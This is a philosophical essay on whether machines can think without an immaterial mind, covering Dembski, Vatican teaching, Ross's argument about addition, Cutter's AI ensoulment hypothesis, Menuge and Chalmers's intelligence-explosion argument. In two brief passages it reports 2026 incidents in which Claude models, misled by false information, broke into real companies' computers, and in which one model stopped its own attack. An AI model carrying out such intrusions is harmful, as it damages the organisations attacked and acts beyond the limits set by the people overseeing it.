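Scientists have sometimes been right to believe in things that nobody could detect. Around 1930, physicists were puzzled because energy seemed to go missing when certain atomic nuclei decayed. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried it off. Experimenters didn't detect one until 1956, but Pauli's proposal was definite. The particle would be light, have no charge, and take a share of the energy in every such decay. Without it, if energy is conserved, the emitted electrons could not have the range of energies that physicists had measured.

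A definition of a non-physical mind would have to answer the same sort of questions:

1. What is it, apart from not being matter?
2. What does it do to matter?
3. Which systems have it, and how can anyone tell?
4. What behaviour is impossible without it?

Dembski later gave a positive account of what exists. According to Mind Matters' *How Informational Realism Subverts Materialism* (2021), he holds that to be real is to be able to exchange information with other things. On this view, a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound because it passes information to its surroundings. But the account covers trees and computers as well as people, so it doesn't distinguish minds from other things. It also brings him surprisingly close to Kurzweil. In *Being as Communion*, quoted in First Things' *The Primacy of Pattern*, Dembski writes that patterns are primary and that matter is an abstraction.

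Dembski says that physical laws "lose their status as absolutes" in his richer world. This makes room for a mind to move a body, but he gives no law for how it does so, and Elisabeth's question to Descartes remains unanswered.

Dembski is no clearer about which systems have the ingredient. He thinks people do and computers don't, but a language model can also type "I'd like to know where I can get some". He needs a reason to think that "I" refers to something extra-material when Kurzweil writes it but not when the model does. Jay Richards, who edited the 2002 book containing the exchange, suggested in the online discussion that we may recognize free agents by an intuition we can't put into words. He said that if we ever had really good reasons to think an AI was acting freely, he would conclude that something more than determinism and chance was at work in it. That is open-minded, but the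 intuition has since done badly. Jones and Bergen's interrogators usually judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human when it played a shy young man or woman.

### Dembski's list in 2026

Dembski was more specific about behaviour. In his 2002 reply he said he had not found evolutionary programs or neural networks that had solved the frame problem, understood language better than a three-year-old, composed a Chopin prelude, or invented complex devices that work only when all their components are in place. He offered these as grounds for doubt, not proof, though in Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003) he called Kurzweil's vision "a pipe dream".

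Machines have plainly surpassed three-year-olds at using language. They can hold their own for fifteen minutes with a suspicious stranger and explain a step in a proof, which a small child can't do. But the child knows what milk tastes like, and she has learned to talk from far fewer words than any language model. If Dembski meant that a machine can't *really* understand language, whatever it says, he was making Searle's claim, and nothing a machine does could count for or against it.

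Dembski used the term *frame problem* for the problem of finding the right frame of reference when information is missing. AI researchers first used it for a narrower puzzle, how to tell a program everything that an action leaves unchanged. In Dembski's 1999 example, a man asks a bartender for a glass of water, the bartender pulls out a gun and shouts at him to get out, and the man says thank you and leaves. The man had hiccups, and the fright cured them. Dembski said that people see this immediately and that computers "haven't a clue".

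Current language models explain the story easily. They may remember the answer, since the joke is old, but they also fill in what is missing from new stories. Kurzweil correctly predicted in the online discussion that hand-written rules would never manage this and that pattern recognition would have to replace them. But models still misjudge their situation. In the security incidents of 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' computers because they thought the computers were part of an exercise, which is a mistake about the frame of reference. The models had been given false information, and a person might have been fooled too, at least at first. Models can therefore do what Dembski said computers couldn't, but not reliably enough for us to trust them with it.

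The devices matter to Dembski because he thinks natural selection can't produce them. Mathematical proofs are not devices, but a long proof has the property he cares about, because removing a step that the rest depends on makes the whole proof fail. AI systems produced several such proofs in 2026, and proof-checking programs found nothing essential missing. Dembski could answer that people designed and trained the systems, just as he said engineers build their own common sense into evolutionary programs. But his list was about what machines would be able to do, wherever the ability came from.

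The Chopin prelude is the hardest item to judge. Computers had been composing music for decades by 2002. The introduction to *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (Writings by Ray Kurzweil) mentions that Kurzweil played a computer's piano piece on television in 1965. In the 1990s the composer David Cope wrote a program that produced mazurkas in Chopin's style. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter played one to an audience at a music school, many of them thought it was by Chopin. Dembski wanted a prelude written "from scratch", and Cope's program recombined material from existing scores. But Chopin borrowed too, following Bach in writing preludes in every major and minor key. Whether any machine has written a prelude as good as his is a matter of taste. Very few people could write one either, so failing to do so isn't evidence that a composer lacks a soul.

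Dembski has since changed his examples. His essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, from around the beginning of 2024, argues that artificial general intelligence is "inherently unattainable". One of his reasons is the amount of data that machines need. A child who heard 200 words a minute, day and night, would have heard only about a billion by the age of ten, while language models train on hundreds of billions. This difference suggests that people learn in some other way, but a machine that needs far more data than a person may still learn to do the same things.

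His other main reason is that AI systems are specialized, and he quotes Descartes on reason as a universal instrument. A chess program plays only chess, and combining it with a program for another game doesn't produce a general learner. He says that even language models are specialized, because using language is one domain. That was already doubtful, because people use language to discuss every other domain, and it is more doubtful now that the same model can chat, write software and work on a proof.

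The essay does give a useful warning about tests. When Tesla's engineers couldn't get a car to drive itself along a difficult road in Los Angeles, they had lane markings painted on it. Dembski objects that this made the task easier without making the car any better at it. He also says he would be impressed by a robot that could speak English, drive safely, learn new board games, play musical instruments and do plumbing. Chatbots and proofs provide little evidence about most of these abilities. He says such a robot would "take us a long way" towards general intelligence, but he doesn't say it would make him doubt the extra-material mind, so it is still unclear what would.

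### Is "physical" any better defined?

Dembski's difficulty is common. In *A Critique of Dualism*, an extract from his book *Matter and Consciousness*, the philosopher Paul Churchland reports the frequent complaint that substance dualists describe mind-stuff in "almost entirely negative" terms, saying that it isn't physical and doesn't depend on any particular body. He grants that this "need not be a fatal flaw", since dualists might learn more. Later in the book, he points out that neuroscientists can describe the brain's parts and how they behave, and asks what dualists can tell us about the soul's parts or the laws it obeys.

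Dualists reply that they do say what the soul is. Descartes held that a mind is a thing whose nature is to think, and he counted every conscious state as thinking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The contemporary dualist J. P. Moreland similarly makes consciousness the essence of the soul. On this view, each of us knows the soul's nature from the inside, and it isn't a mysterious cause behind our experiences. Edward Feser (2009) accuses Churchland of ignoring the best recent defences of dualism, including Richard Swinburne's *The Evolution of the Soul* (1986).

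Swinburne compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to a socket: the bulb lights up only when it is plugged in and the current is on. The comparison explains why a blow to the head can knock someone out even if the soul does the thinking. It is less useful for ruling out thinking machines, because people can make sockets, and so might make a machine that a soul could plug into. Swinburne would need to add that a soul fits only a brain, and say why.

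"A thing whose essence is consciousness" is a positive description. It describes what a soul has in common with our own experience, but doesn't explain how a soul solves an equation or finds the right word, which are the abilities at issue. Churchland made a related point about the thought experiment in which Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she finally sees red, she seems to learn something, which suggests that the physical facts leave something out. Churchland supposes instead that she knows every fact about "ectoplasm", his joke name for mind-stuff. As Feser (2010) reports the argument, Mary would still have something to learn, so the thought experiment would refute substance dualism just as well as materialism. A dualist can reply that knowing everything about a soul includes knowing what its experiences are like, but a physicalist could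 try the same reply for brains.

Dualists can also make the same complaint about physicalism, because "physical" is hard to define too. Zimmerman notes that we need to know what "mental" and "physical" mean before asking whether mental and physical properties are distinct. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out a dilemma. If "physical" means whatever present-day physics describes, the claim that everything is physical is almost certainly false, because present-day physics is incomplete. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what the claim amounts to, and a finished physics might include minds. Some physicalists avoid the dilemma by defining the physical as whatever is not fundamentally mental. They then describe matter by saying what it isn't, which is what Churchland accused dualists of doing with the mind.

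Hempel's dilemma is a serious problem for the view that *everything* is physical, but much less of one for the claim that a particular machine can do a particular thing. Engineers know what a processor contains and which laws its transistors follow, and discoveries about the ultimate nature of matter won't change the fact that the processor produced a proof.

### Where the definition matters

Someone can refuse to call a machine intelligent without defining the mental substance. She might use the word only for beings with a first-person point of view, which each of us knows from at least one example. She will have trouble deciding which machines qualify, and other people may use the word differently, but she isn't predicting that a machine will fail at any task.

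In principle, someone could show that people do things no physical system can do, and leave the cause for later. Astronomers inferred unseen matter from the motion of galaxies in this way, before they had any idea what it was. Lucas attempted such a proof with Gödel's theorem. Dembski has no comparable result. His list contains only things that computers hadn't done yet, so his claim that they never will depends on the extra ingredient. Unless he can say what it contributes, nobody can tell whether a program might contribute the same thing.

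The same goes for anyone who says that machines can't improve themselves without the extra ingredient. Dembski comes close to naming what it contributes. Mind Matters' *William Dembski* (2024) summarizes one of his arguments as the claim that AI will collapse unless humans keep supplying it with novel information. This has some basis, because models do get worse when engineers repeatedly train them on their own unfiltered output. But Dembski's essay also describes AlphaZero, a program that became very strong at chess by playing millions of games against itself. He replies that chess has clear rules for who has won. Mathematics also has clear rules for success, and a machine can use a proof checker to find out which of its new ideas work. Nothing about the checker is extra-material.

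## The soul in Catholic teaching, and whether a machine could have one

The Catholic Church's teaching about the soul depends on the idea that a form holds each thing together, an idea much older than Dembski's argument with Kurzweil. The Church holds that people have immaterial souls, but it doesn't share Descartes's view that the soul is a separate thinking thing. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, applies this teaching to AI.

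### Performing tasks and thinking

The Vatican concedes that AI can produce text and images indistinguishable from human work, often matching or surpassing human speed and skill. It also accepts that AI adapts to new situations and finds solutions its programmers did not foresee, which Descartes thought no machine could do.

The Vatican objects to how AI researchers use the word "intelligence". It says human intelligence belongs to the whole person, while researchers use the word functionally, for the ability to produce the right results, and often assume that thinking breaks down into steps a machine can copy. Its example is the Turing test, which judges a machine's responses "regardless of how those responses are generated". The Vatican calls this functional view reductive because it leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity, and our aesthetic, moral and religious sense. It concludes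 that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

The objection about how responses are produced is much like Block's. The list of omissions is less convincing, because a judge in a Turing test can ask about a moral dilemma or a line of poetry, and Turing imagined a judge asking about poetry.

The Vatican takes its account of thinking from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who distinguished two sides of a single power. Reason (*ratio*) moves step by step from one claim to the next, while intellect (*intellectus*) grasps directly that something is true. For example, a person uses reason to check a proof line by line and intellect to see why it had to work. The Vatican adds that a person's body, feelings and relationships shape both, and that we can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in ways that no device working only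 with data can match.

Some of these limits may be temporary. The Vatican says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment and that it lacks a physical body, which a robot would have. Presumably the Vatican means a living body, but then it needs to explain why life matters. It also says human intelligence is capable of surprising insights. Judged by its result, the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem in 2026 was an insight. Because the Vatican has conceded so much about results, it needs to say that insight depends on what happens inside the machine, which would mean that no result could count.

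The Vatican also has an ethical reason for caution. If we equate intelligence with performing tasks, we may start to value people for the work they can do, and an unborn child or an unconscious patient can do none. But a person's worth could be independent of their abilities even if machines did think, so someone who agrees with the Vatican about human dignity can still call a capable machine intelligent.

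Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and that he compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel. Spirituality & Practice's *Magnifica Humanitas* quotes him: "No computational system, however sophisticated, can create a heart that gives itself". He adds that no such system can create a conscience that tells good from evil. The quoted sentence goes further than the 2025 note because it does not include the qualifier "currently".

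The National Catholic Register's *AI Has No Soul — and Never Will* argues that "all possible AI systems, no matter how advanced", lack intellect and will, because the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, treats both as powers of a spiritual soul. That conclusion follows only if no AI system could have a spiritual soul, and Turing had already asked what would stop God from giving a machine one.

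### A soul that is not a part

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle mocked Descartes's picture of a mind inside a body as "the ghost in the machine". The Vatican also rejects this picture and says that spirit and matter together make up a single nature. In its view, the soul is not just an immaterial part inside the body, and the body is not a shell around the soul.

This view comes from Aristotle by way of Aquinas. Both held that the soul is the *form* of a living body. A form is what makes some matter the kind of thing it is, as a shape makes a lump of bronze into a statue. A living thing's form also includes the organization and powers by which it grows, senses and, in our case, thinks. Aristotle said that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul. On this view, a corpse is no longer a human body, because its matter has lost the form that made it one.

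Several objections to Descartes therefore don't apply directly to this view. Elisabeth asked how something with no surface could push a body, but a statue's shape doesn't push the bronze. Kim asked what pairs each soul with its own body, but a statue's shape doesn't need anything to pair it with the statue.

The Catholic soul is more than a pattern, though, because the Church teaches that it survives death, whereas a statue's shape is lost when the statue melts. Aquinas argued that the soul can survive because understanding, unlike seeing, is not the work of any bodily organ. The Vatican likewise says that the soul gives the intellect its power to go beyond the material world, but adds that the human spirit doesn't normally know anything without the body. This leaves a narrower version of Elisabeth's question: how could an insight that is not a physical event affect what a mathematician's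 hand writes?

For a follower of Aristotle, a computer is an artefact whose organization comes from its designers. An acorn tends by its own nature to become an oak, but a computer's metal has no such tendency to calculate. A computer is therefore not a living body and has no soul in Aristotle's sense. This rules out thinking machines only if thinking requires such a soul, so the Catholic view needs an argument that matter alone can't think.

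### Plus, or something very like it

The American philosopher James Ross gave probably the best modern argument for this, and it needs no harder example than addition. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued that when we add, we follow one definite rule, and that no physical process can be that definite. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument and sets it out like this:

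1. All formal thinking, such as adding, is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

"Determinate" means that there is a fact about which rule the thinking follows, covering every case the rule applies to. Step 2 relies on an example from Saul Kripke. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Your answers so far fit both the ordinary rule, plus, and a rule Kripke calls "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

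Most people have added larger numbers than that, so Ross moves the point where the rules differ out of reach. In a simplified form, his rule gives the ordinary sum if the second number is below 10⁴⁰, and one more than the sum otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus | Ross's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 1 and 10⁴⁰ | 10⁴⁰ + 1 | 5 | 10⁴⁰ + 2 |

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display gives 125 for 68 + 57, which rules out quus if the calculator is working properly. But nobody can type 10⁴⁰ into it, so everything it will ever do fits both plus and Ross's rule. A bigger machine has the same problem, because we can always pick a rule with a higher threshold.

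Kripke also asked what we should say if the calculator gave 5 for 68 and 57. We would call it broken, but only because we think its makers meant it to add. If they had meant it to compute quus, the same circuits giving the same answer would be working correctly. Ross and Feser conclude that nothing in the machine itself determines which rule it follows.

Ross thinks that people are different. When he adds 11 and 11, he is doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22, and the right sum even for numbers too long to say. He makes the same point about logic. "If it rained, the street is wet; it rained; so the street is wet" is valid because no argument of that form can lead from truth to falsehood. If it were never settled whether we reason in that form or in one that fails in some remote case, none of our arguments would really be valid. Ross says a machine "adds the way puppets walk",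 meaning that it only simulates addition.

### Replies to Ross

An engineer would probably start with the circuits. A calculator works through the columns and carries, like the man with the pamphlet in Levesque's game. To follow Ross's rule it would need an extra component to detect the threshold, and anyone who opened it could see that it has none. The philosopher Peter Dillard made a similar objection, that a circuit which switches on when *both* its inputs are on is physically different from one which needs only *either*. Feser answers that nothing in the physics distinguishes a working circuit of one kind from a broken circuit of the other. That is fair for a single output but strange for a whole calculator, since by the same standard almost any machine might be a broken version of a different one. Ross could still insist that we are the ones who decide how the calculator continues when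 we imagine it with forty more columns that work like the first eight.

The puzzle also applies to people, which is how Kripke originally meant it. Your past answers, your mental images and the words you said to yourself all fit more than one rule. Feser replies that images and sensations belong to the body anyway, and that the intellect's grasp of a concept is something else. Perhaps so, but neither he nor Ross explains what it is about an immaterial intellect that makes it follow plus and not a rival rule. If it is enough to say that a soul simply grasps the rule, a physicalist could say that a brain simply grasps it. (Dembski's critics wanted the same kind of explanation from him.)

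Someone could also accept that our thoughts are never perfectly definite. W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett held views of this kind. Ross calls the cost "astronomical", and argues that the view defeats itself, because to deny that we ever really add, we have to think definitely about what adding would be. But people can deny that a man is tall without there being an exact height at which tallness begins, so denying something doesn't always require a perfectly definite thought about it. Mathematics is a harder case, since a theorem about all whole numbers seems to leave no number out, and physicalists need to explain how a finite brain can have a thought like that.

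Brian Leftow, another philosopher, tentatively suggested that what a thought is about could depend on the brain together with its surroundings, including the teachers who corrected our sums. Feser replies that we could treat the whole universe as one large calculator and ask the same question about it. This reply works if the only evidence is a finite list of outputs, but it is much weaker if how the mechanism works also counts as evidence.

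Robert Pasnau objects to Aquinas that a thought about something immaterial needn't be immaterial, just as a thought about a red car isn't red. Feser denies that this objection also applies to Ross, because Ross claims that the act of adding is itself definite, not just the sum.

Even if Ross is right, he hasn't found anything that a machine will fail to do. He allows that machines may get the right results more reliably than we do. On his view, Claude's five-page counterexample only simulates a proof, but a mathematician who follows each step is really reasoning, and she finds that the counterexample works. A machine that only simulated engineering could likewise produce real processors. The argument therefore supports a claim about the word "intelligent", not about behaviour or a singularity.

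Ross's argument also makes outputs useless as evidence of a soul. Lazzari (2024) asks in *AI/ML Chatbots' Souls, or Transformers*, from a standpoint inspired by Aquinas, whether chatbots' command of language justifies saying that they have immaterial souls. Ross would have to say no, because no amount of correct output can show which rule a system is following, or whether it is following one at all.

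### Aliens, embryos and computers

Ross concludes that matter *alone* can't think. But people who believe in souls don't think human bodies can think on their own either. Brian Cutter, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, asks what follows for machines, and the blog post *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* discusses his answer alongside Leo's encyclical.

In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Cutter assumes for the sake of argument that substance dualism is true of people. He also assumes that engineers will one day build a machine that can do more or less everything a person can, with an internal organization that resembles a brain's, at least in outline. Given both assumptions, he thinks we should put the chance that some future AI systems will have souls above about 25%, but that we can't justify more than a middling degree of belief.

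His first argument is an analogy. Suppose we meet aliens who talk, build machines and make art, and whose nervous systems work roughly like ours, but who are made of green goo. If we have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that they do too. A human-like AI also differs from us in being made of something else. Anyone who treats the two cases differently must name something that souls require and that the aliens have but the AI lacks. It can't be carbon chemistry, because the aliens lack that, or behaviour or organization, because the AI has those.

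Life is the obvious candidate, but if green goo can be alive, "life" must mean something abstract, such as growing, reproducing and keeping internal conditions steady, and an AI might do versions of all of these. Whether to call that AI alive could be just a choice of words, as it arguably is for viruses, but whether it has a soul could not be. A Catholic might object that a soul is by definition what makes a body alive. Cutter answers that he is asking about the immaterial basis of thought, which anyone who prefers can call a "spirit".

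This answer doesn't fully address Aquinas's view that the same soul makes a person both grow and think. If he was right, there is no separate thinking spirit to add to a lifeless machine. Cutter replies that we need some way to recognize a genuine living unity. We would look for parts that work together, pursue goals and develop over time, and a future AI might have such parts too.

Being man-made does not rule out having a soul. Cutter imagines scientists assembling a human embryo molecule by molecule, which would very plausibly receive a soul. Catholics have particular reason to agree, since their Church objects to conceiving children in laboratories but regards those children as fully human. The designers' own purposes don't matter either. If scientists made a dog only because they liked floppy ears, its ears would still be for hearing.

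The last candidate is physical. If souls move bodies, then the aliens' brains must sometimes do things that physics can't account for, and perhaps computers never do. Cutter points out that nobody has observed such events in human brains, so we could hardly count on finding them in aliens. For future AI, he suggests putting two computers in the same physical state, running the same program on the same input, and comparing the results. If souls bring free will, the results should sometimes differ. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the computers have souls, thinks souls would produce a difference half the time, and is certain that soulless machines would always match. If the results match, their confidence should drop to one in three. If the results differ, they should be certain that the computers have souls.

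The evidence about computers like today's is less balanced than Cutter's treatment of future machines might suggest. Engineers rely on a chip to do the same thing every time it starts from the same state, and when it doesn't, they look for a faulty component or a stray particle. They also know what each transistor should do, which nobody knows about each neuron. Cutter accepts that such a predictable machine might not suit a soul with free choice. But he says it could still suit a soul whose choices follow from its reasons, and that future computers may be less predictable.

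### What a soul could use

Cutter's second argument offers a reason why souls would join some physical systems and not others, which Swinburne's comparison of the soul to a light bulb leaves unexplained. He conjectures that a soul comes to any physical system that is *fit* to have one, meaning a system whose structure can work together with a soul. Human bodies are fit because the senses produce detailed internal states that match the surroundings, the muscles can express fine differences in thought, and the brain's memory gives the soul something like a scratch pad. A soul joined to a rock would know almost nothing beyond the rough temperature of the air, and it could do nothing with that knowledge. Since the human body's advantages come from its organization and not its material, a machine organized like us would also be fit to have a soul.

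If dualism is true, this conjecture explains why people have souls and rocks and corpses don't. But the rule that souls come to living human bodies explains those cases equally well, and we have no others to test the two rules on. Cutter admits that his conjecture is speculative. It might also imply that the whole population of China would have a single soul if people there signalled to each other by radio as neurons do. He isn't sure that this result is unacceptable, and says one could avoid it by adding that no part of a thing with a soul may have a soul of its own.

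Copying raises a further problem. Thousands of people can talk to the same language model at once, on many different chips. A dualist who took Cutter's view of such systems would have to say whether this involved one soul or thousands, and what happened to the soul or souls when the conversations ended. Cutter thinks these questions would have real answers, even if we couldn't find them. Dualists already face a version of the problem with identical twins, who begin as a single embryo.

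Engineers would only have to build something suitable for a soul. God might then create the soul itself, as the Church teaches that he does for every human being. Turing made the same point in his remark about mansions for souls, which Cutter quotes. Even Pope Leo's sentence, read strictly, denies only that a computational system can *create* a heart or a conscience. He very likely meant to rule out more, but doing so would require a further premise about what God will do.

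### Menuge against machine minds

Angus Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, is also a substance dualist. Asked in Mind Matters' *Will AI Change — or Eliminate — the Mind-Body Problem?* whether dualism means AI will never strictly duplicate human performance, he said he thought it did. He expected machines that could solve problems in areas they weren't trained on, but saw no reason why greater complexity would make them aware of anything or give them thoughts that are really about something.

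In the lecture outline *Artificial Intelligence and the Metaphysics of Mind*, Menuge calls the ability to solve such problems "operational" intelligence. "Intrinsic" intelligence also requires a subject who has goals and understands the problem. He thinks even the most sophisticated AI would have hardly any more intrinsic intelligence than a pocket calculator. His two kinds correspond closely to the behavioural and psychological senses of the word, so when he says "never" he mostly means the psychological sense.

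Cutter can agree that complexity doesn't produce a soul. Many dualists believe that embryos have souls without thinking that an embryo's complexity produces them. Menuge's reasons show, at most, that building a machine isn't enough to make a mind, while Cutter is asking whether a soul might join the machine anyway. The same reply applies to Menuge's argument that a thought must belong to a single subject, while a computer is a shifting collection of separable parts. A brain has many parts too, and dualists explain why a person is still one subject by saying that the person has a soul.

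*Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (Menuge, 2025) relies less on dualism. Menuge argues that five powers will probably remain beyond any purely physical system: insight into why something is true, awareness of where one's own instructions are leading, free will, knowledge of necessary truths, and creativity that does more than recombine what exists. He says these arguments don't depend on his own view of the soul. He discussed the paper again in September 2026 on the podcast Intelligent Design the Future (*Angus Menuge*, 2026).

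He argues that a logic student with insight into why a rule is valid will keep to it through months of bad arguments, whereas engineers could retrain a language model on fallacies until it stopped following the rule. But retraining changes the connections inside the network, so it is more like operating on the student's brain than arguing with her. Some brain injuries also destroy people's ability to reason.

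The argument about instructions is easier to test. A colleague of Menuge's put two entries in the index of a book, "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". A reader notices the trap and stops, while a simple looping program runs until something outside it stops it. But a language model shown the two entries can explain the joke, and one of the models in the 2026 security incidents stopped its own attack. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will run for ever, but nobody has shown that people can do this either.

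Menuge also asks how a computer could know about numbers or the laws of logic, since they aren't in space or time and so can't act on a physical object. But on the usual view of numbers, they don't act on anything, so a soul would be no better able to detect them than a computer.

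## Chalmers's intelligence explosion, measured by behaviour alone

Menuge and Cutter disagree about whether a machine could have a soul, but a machine that kept designing better machines would transform the world with or without one. Chalmers relied on this in his 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion. He broke Good's short 1965 passage into steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He worded the steps so that a machine's intelligence is measured only by its behaviour.

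### From human level to far beyond it

In this argument, Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he puts at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
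3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that there are no "defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately did not define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would have made his conclusion almost empty.

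Chalmers's main argument that there will be AI is based on *emulating* the brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate pattern of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. He thinks people will eventually be able to emulate it, because they keep getting better at simulating physical processes and there seems to be no limit to how closely they could do so. The emulation would behave roughly as a person does, so it would count as AI.

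Each part of this argument has opponents. Lucas denied that the mind is a machine, and Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that a computer could emulate it. Chalmers replies to Penrose and Dreyfus that the artificial system need not be a conventional computer. Dreyfus thought the brain doesn't work by applying rules to symbols, but he allowed that it might be another sort of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. Engineers can build such networks too, and all language models are networks of this kind.

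Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about it will be living on such a planet. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his 2012 reply to commentators and relied mainly on emulation.

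To get from AI to AI+, engineers need a method they can improve, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. People reliably produce human-level intelligence by having children, but nobody knows how to improve that method so that every child is a genius. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still average. A program that learns is more promising, because engineers can look for a better learning algorithm or train the program for longer.

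For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on Good's argument that each machine can design a better one.

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. If Chen and colleagues are right that human-level AI already exists, he was too cautious. Some forecasters he cites expected too much too soon, such as Yudkowsky, who predicted in 1996 that a singularity would happen by 2021.

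### Why he counts only behaviour

Searle and Block object to the last part of the emulation argument because they think a simulated brain could behave like a person and still lack understanding or intelligence. Chalmers disagrees. He thinks a system that copies a brain's computational structure copies the mind too. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because he stipulates that intelligence, for this argument, is "to be measured wholly in terms of behaviour and behavioural dispositions", and he counts only physical outputs as behaviour.

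Neither objection applies if intelligence is measured by behaviour alone. Searle could accept the whole argument and add only that the machines wouldn't understand the processors they designed. His 2014 complaint that a superintelligence would have no real motives doesn't affect the argument either.

Chalmers's behavioural definition of intelligence leaves his claim open to evidence, though it may look like cheating to define a word so that opponents can't object. If machines stop producing better designs, he is wrong, whatever anyone thinks about minds. Lucas refused to call a successful device a machine, and Dembski defined machines as having nothing non-physical in them, and both definitions protect a claim from evidence. But Chalmers's definition also means he proves less. His conclusion would hold in a world run by superintelligent zombies, which have no conscious experience, and most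 people would care very much whether that was the world they were getting.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that intelligence requires understanding and isn't just information processing. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his argument never equated intelligence with information processing, and that it still works if intelligence means understanding. Emulating a brain should give us a machine with human-level understanding, and better methods should give us machines with more. Those machines should then be able to create others with even greater understanding.

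This is a good reply to Greenfield but not to Searle, who denies that simulating a brain produces any understanding. Chalmers needs the behavioural version to answer Searle. If understanding helps a system to design better machines, the behavioural measure will register the improvement. If understanding makes no difference to the designs, an explosion can happen without it.

Other commentators thought that AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could supply both by putting the AI in a robot and surrounding it with other intelligent systems.

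### An explosion without "intelligence"

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing. A person can be very good at algebra and bad at judging character, and it isn't obvious that one scale could rank a person, an octopus and a chess program. So Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H.

G is a *self-amplifying* capacity, meaning systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming ability might be one, since a good enough programmer could write a program that programs better than they do. H is any capacity we care about that rises along with G, such as the ability to do science or make weapons.

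For the proof, let G(x) be the amount of G that system x has, and let G′(x) be the largest amount of G in any system that x could create.

1. Suppose we can create a system with more G than we have. Call ourselves A₀ and the new system A₁, and let δ be the ratio of G(A₁) to G(A₀), which is greater than 1.
2. Suppose also that a rise in G always brings at least a proportionate rise in G′. Then G′(A₁) is at least δ times G′(A₀).
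3. G′(A₀) is at least G(A₁), because we did create A₁. So A₁ can create a system, A₂, with at least δ times as much G as A₁ has.
4. The same reasoning applies to A₂ and to every later system. After n generations, G can be at least δⁿ times what we have.

The assumption in line 2 is the *proportionality thesis*, which for intelligence means that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. H needs only a looser connection to G. For any amount of H, some large enough amount of G has to bring it about.

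That connection could fail. For example, Chalmers doesn't find it especially plausible that better designers would be happier, though they might be better at creating happy systems. An explosion in programming ability alone would be less important than one that also produced new physics and medicines.

### Two sums

If each generation is 10% better than the last (δ = 1.1), a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

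Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying 1.1 by 1.05, 1.025 and so on for ever gives about 1.214, so the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Nearly all of it comes in the first five generations.

| Generations | Level if every gain is 10% | Level if the gains keep halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
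| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

Gains can also shrink more slowly. If the first gain is 10%, the second is half of 10%, the third is a third of 10%, and so on, the total has no upper limit. But a hundredfold rise would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, which at one generation per second is more than a hundred times the age of the universe. So even endless improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion.

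Neither of Chalmers's cases includes a term for a mind. Someone who thinks machines need understanding or a soul could still use these calculations by predicting that the gains of machines that lack it will soon shrink. That prediction would be useful because engineers could test it by measuring the gains.

McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each new system must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. That answers the objection as McDermott put it, but we still need a reason to think that each system could create a successor that much better.

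Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their ability to design things was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that a small difference in ability can have large effects. But the thesis is about how *intelligent* the products are, and no computer that Turing designed was nearly as intelligent as he was.

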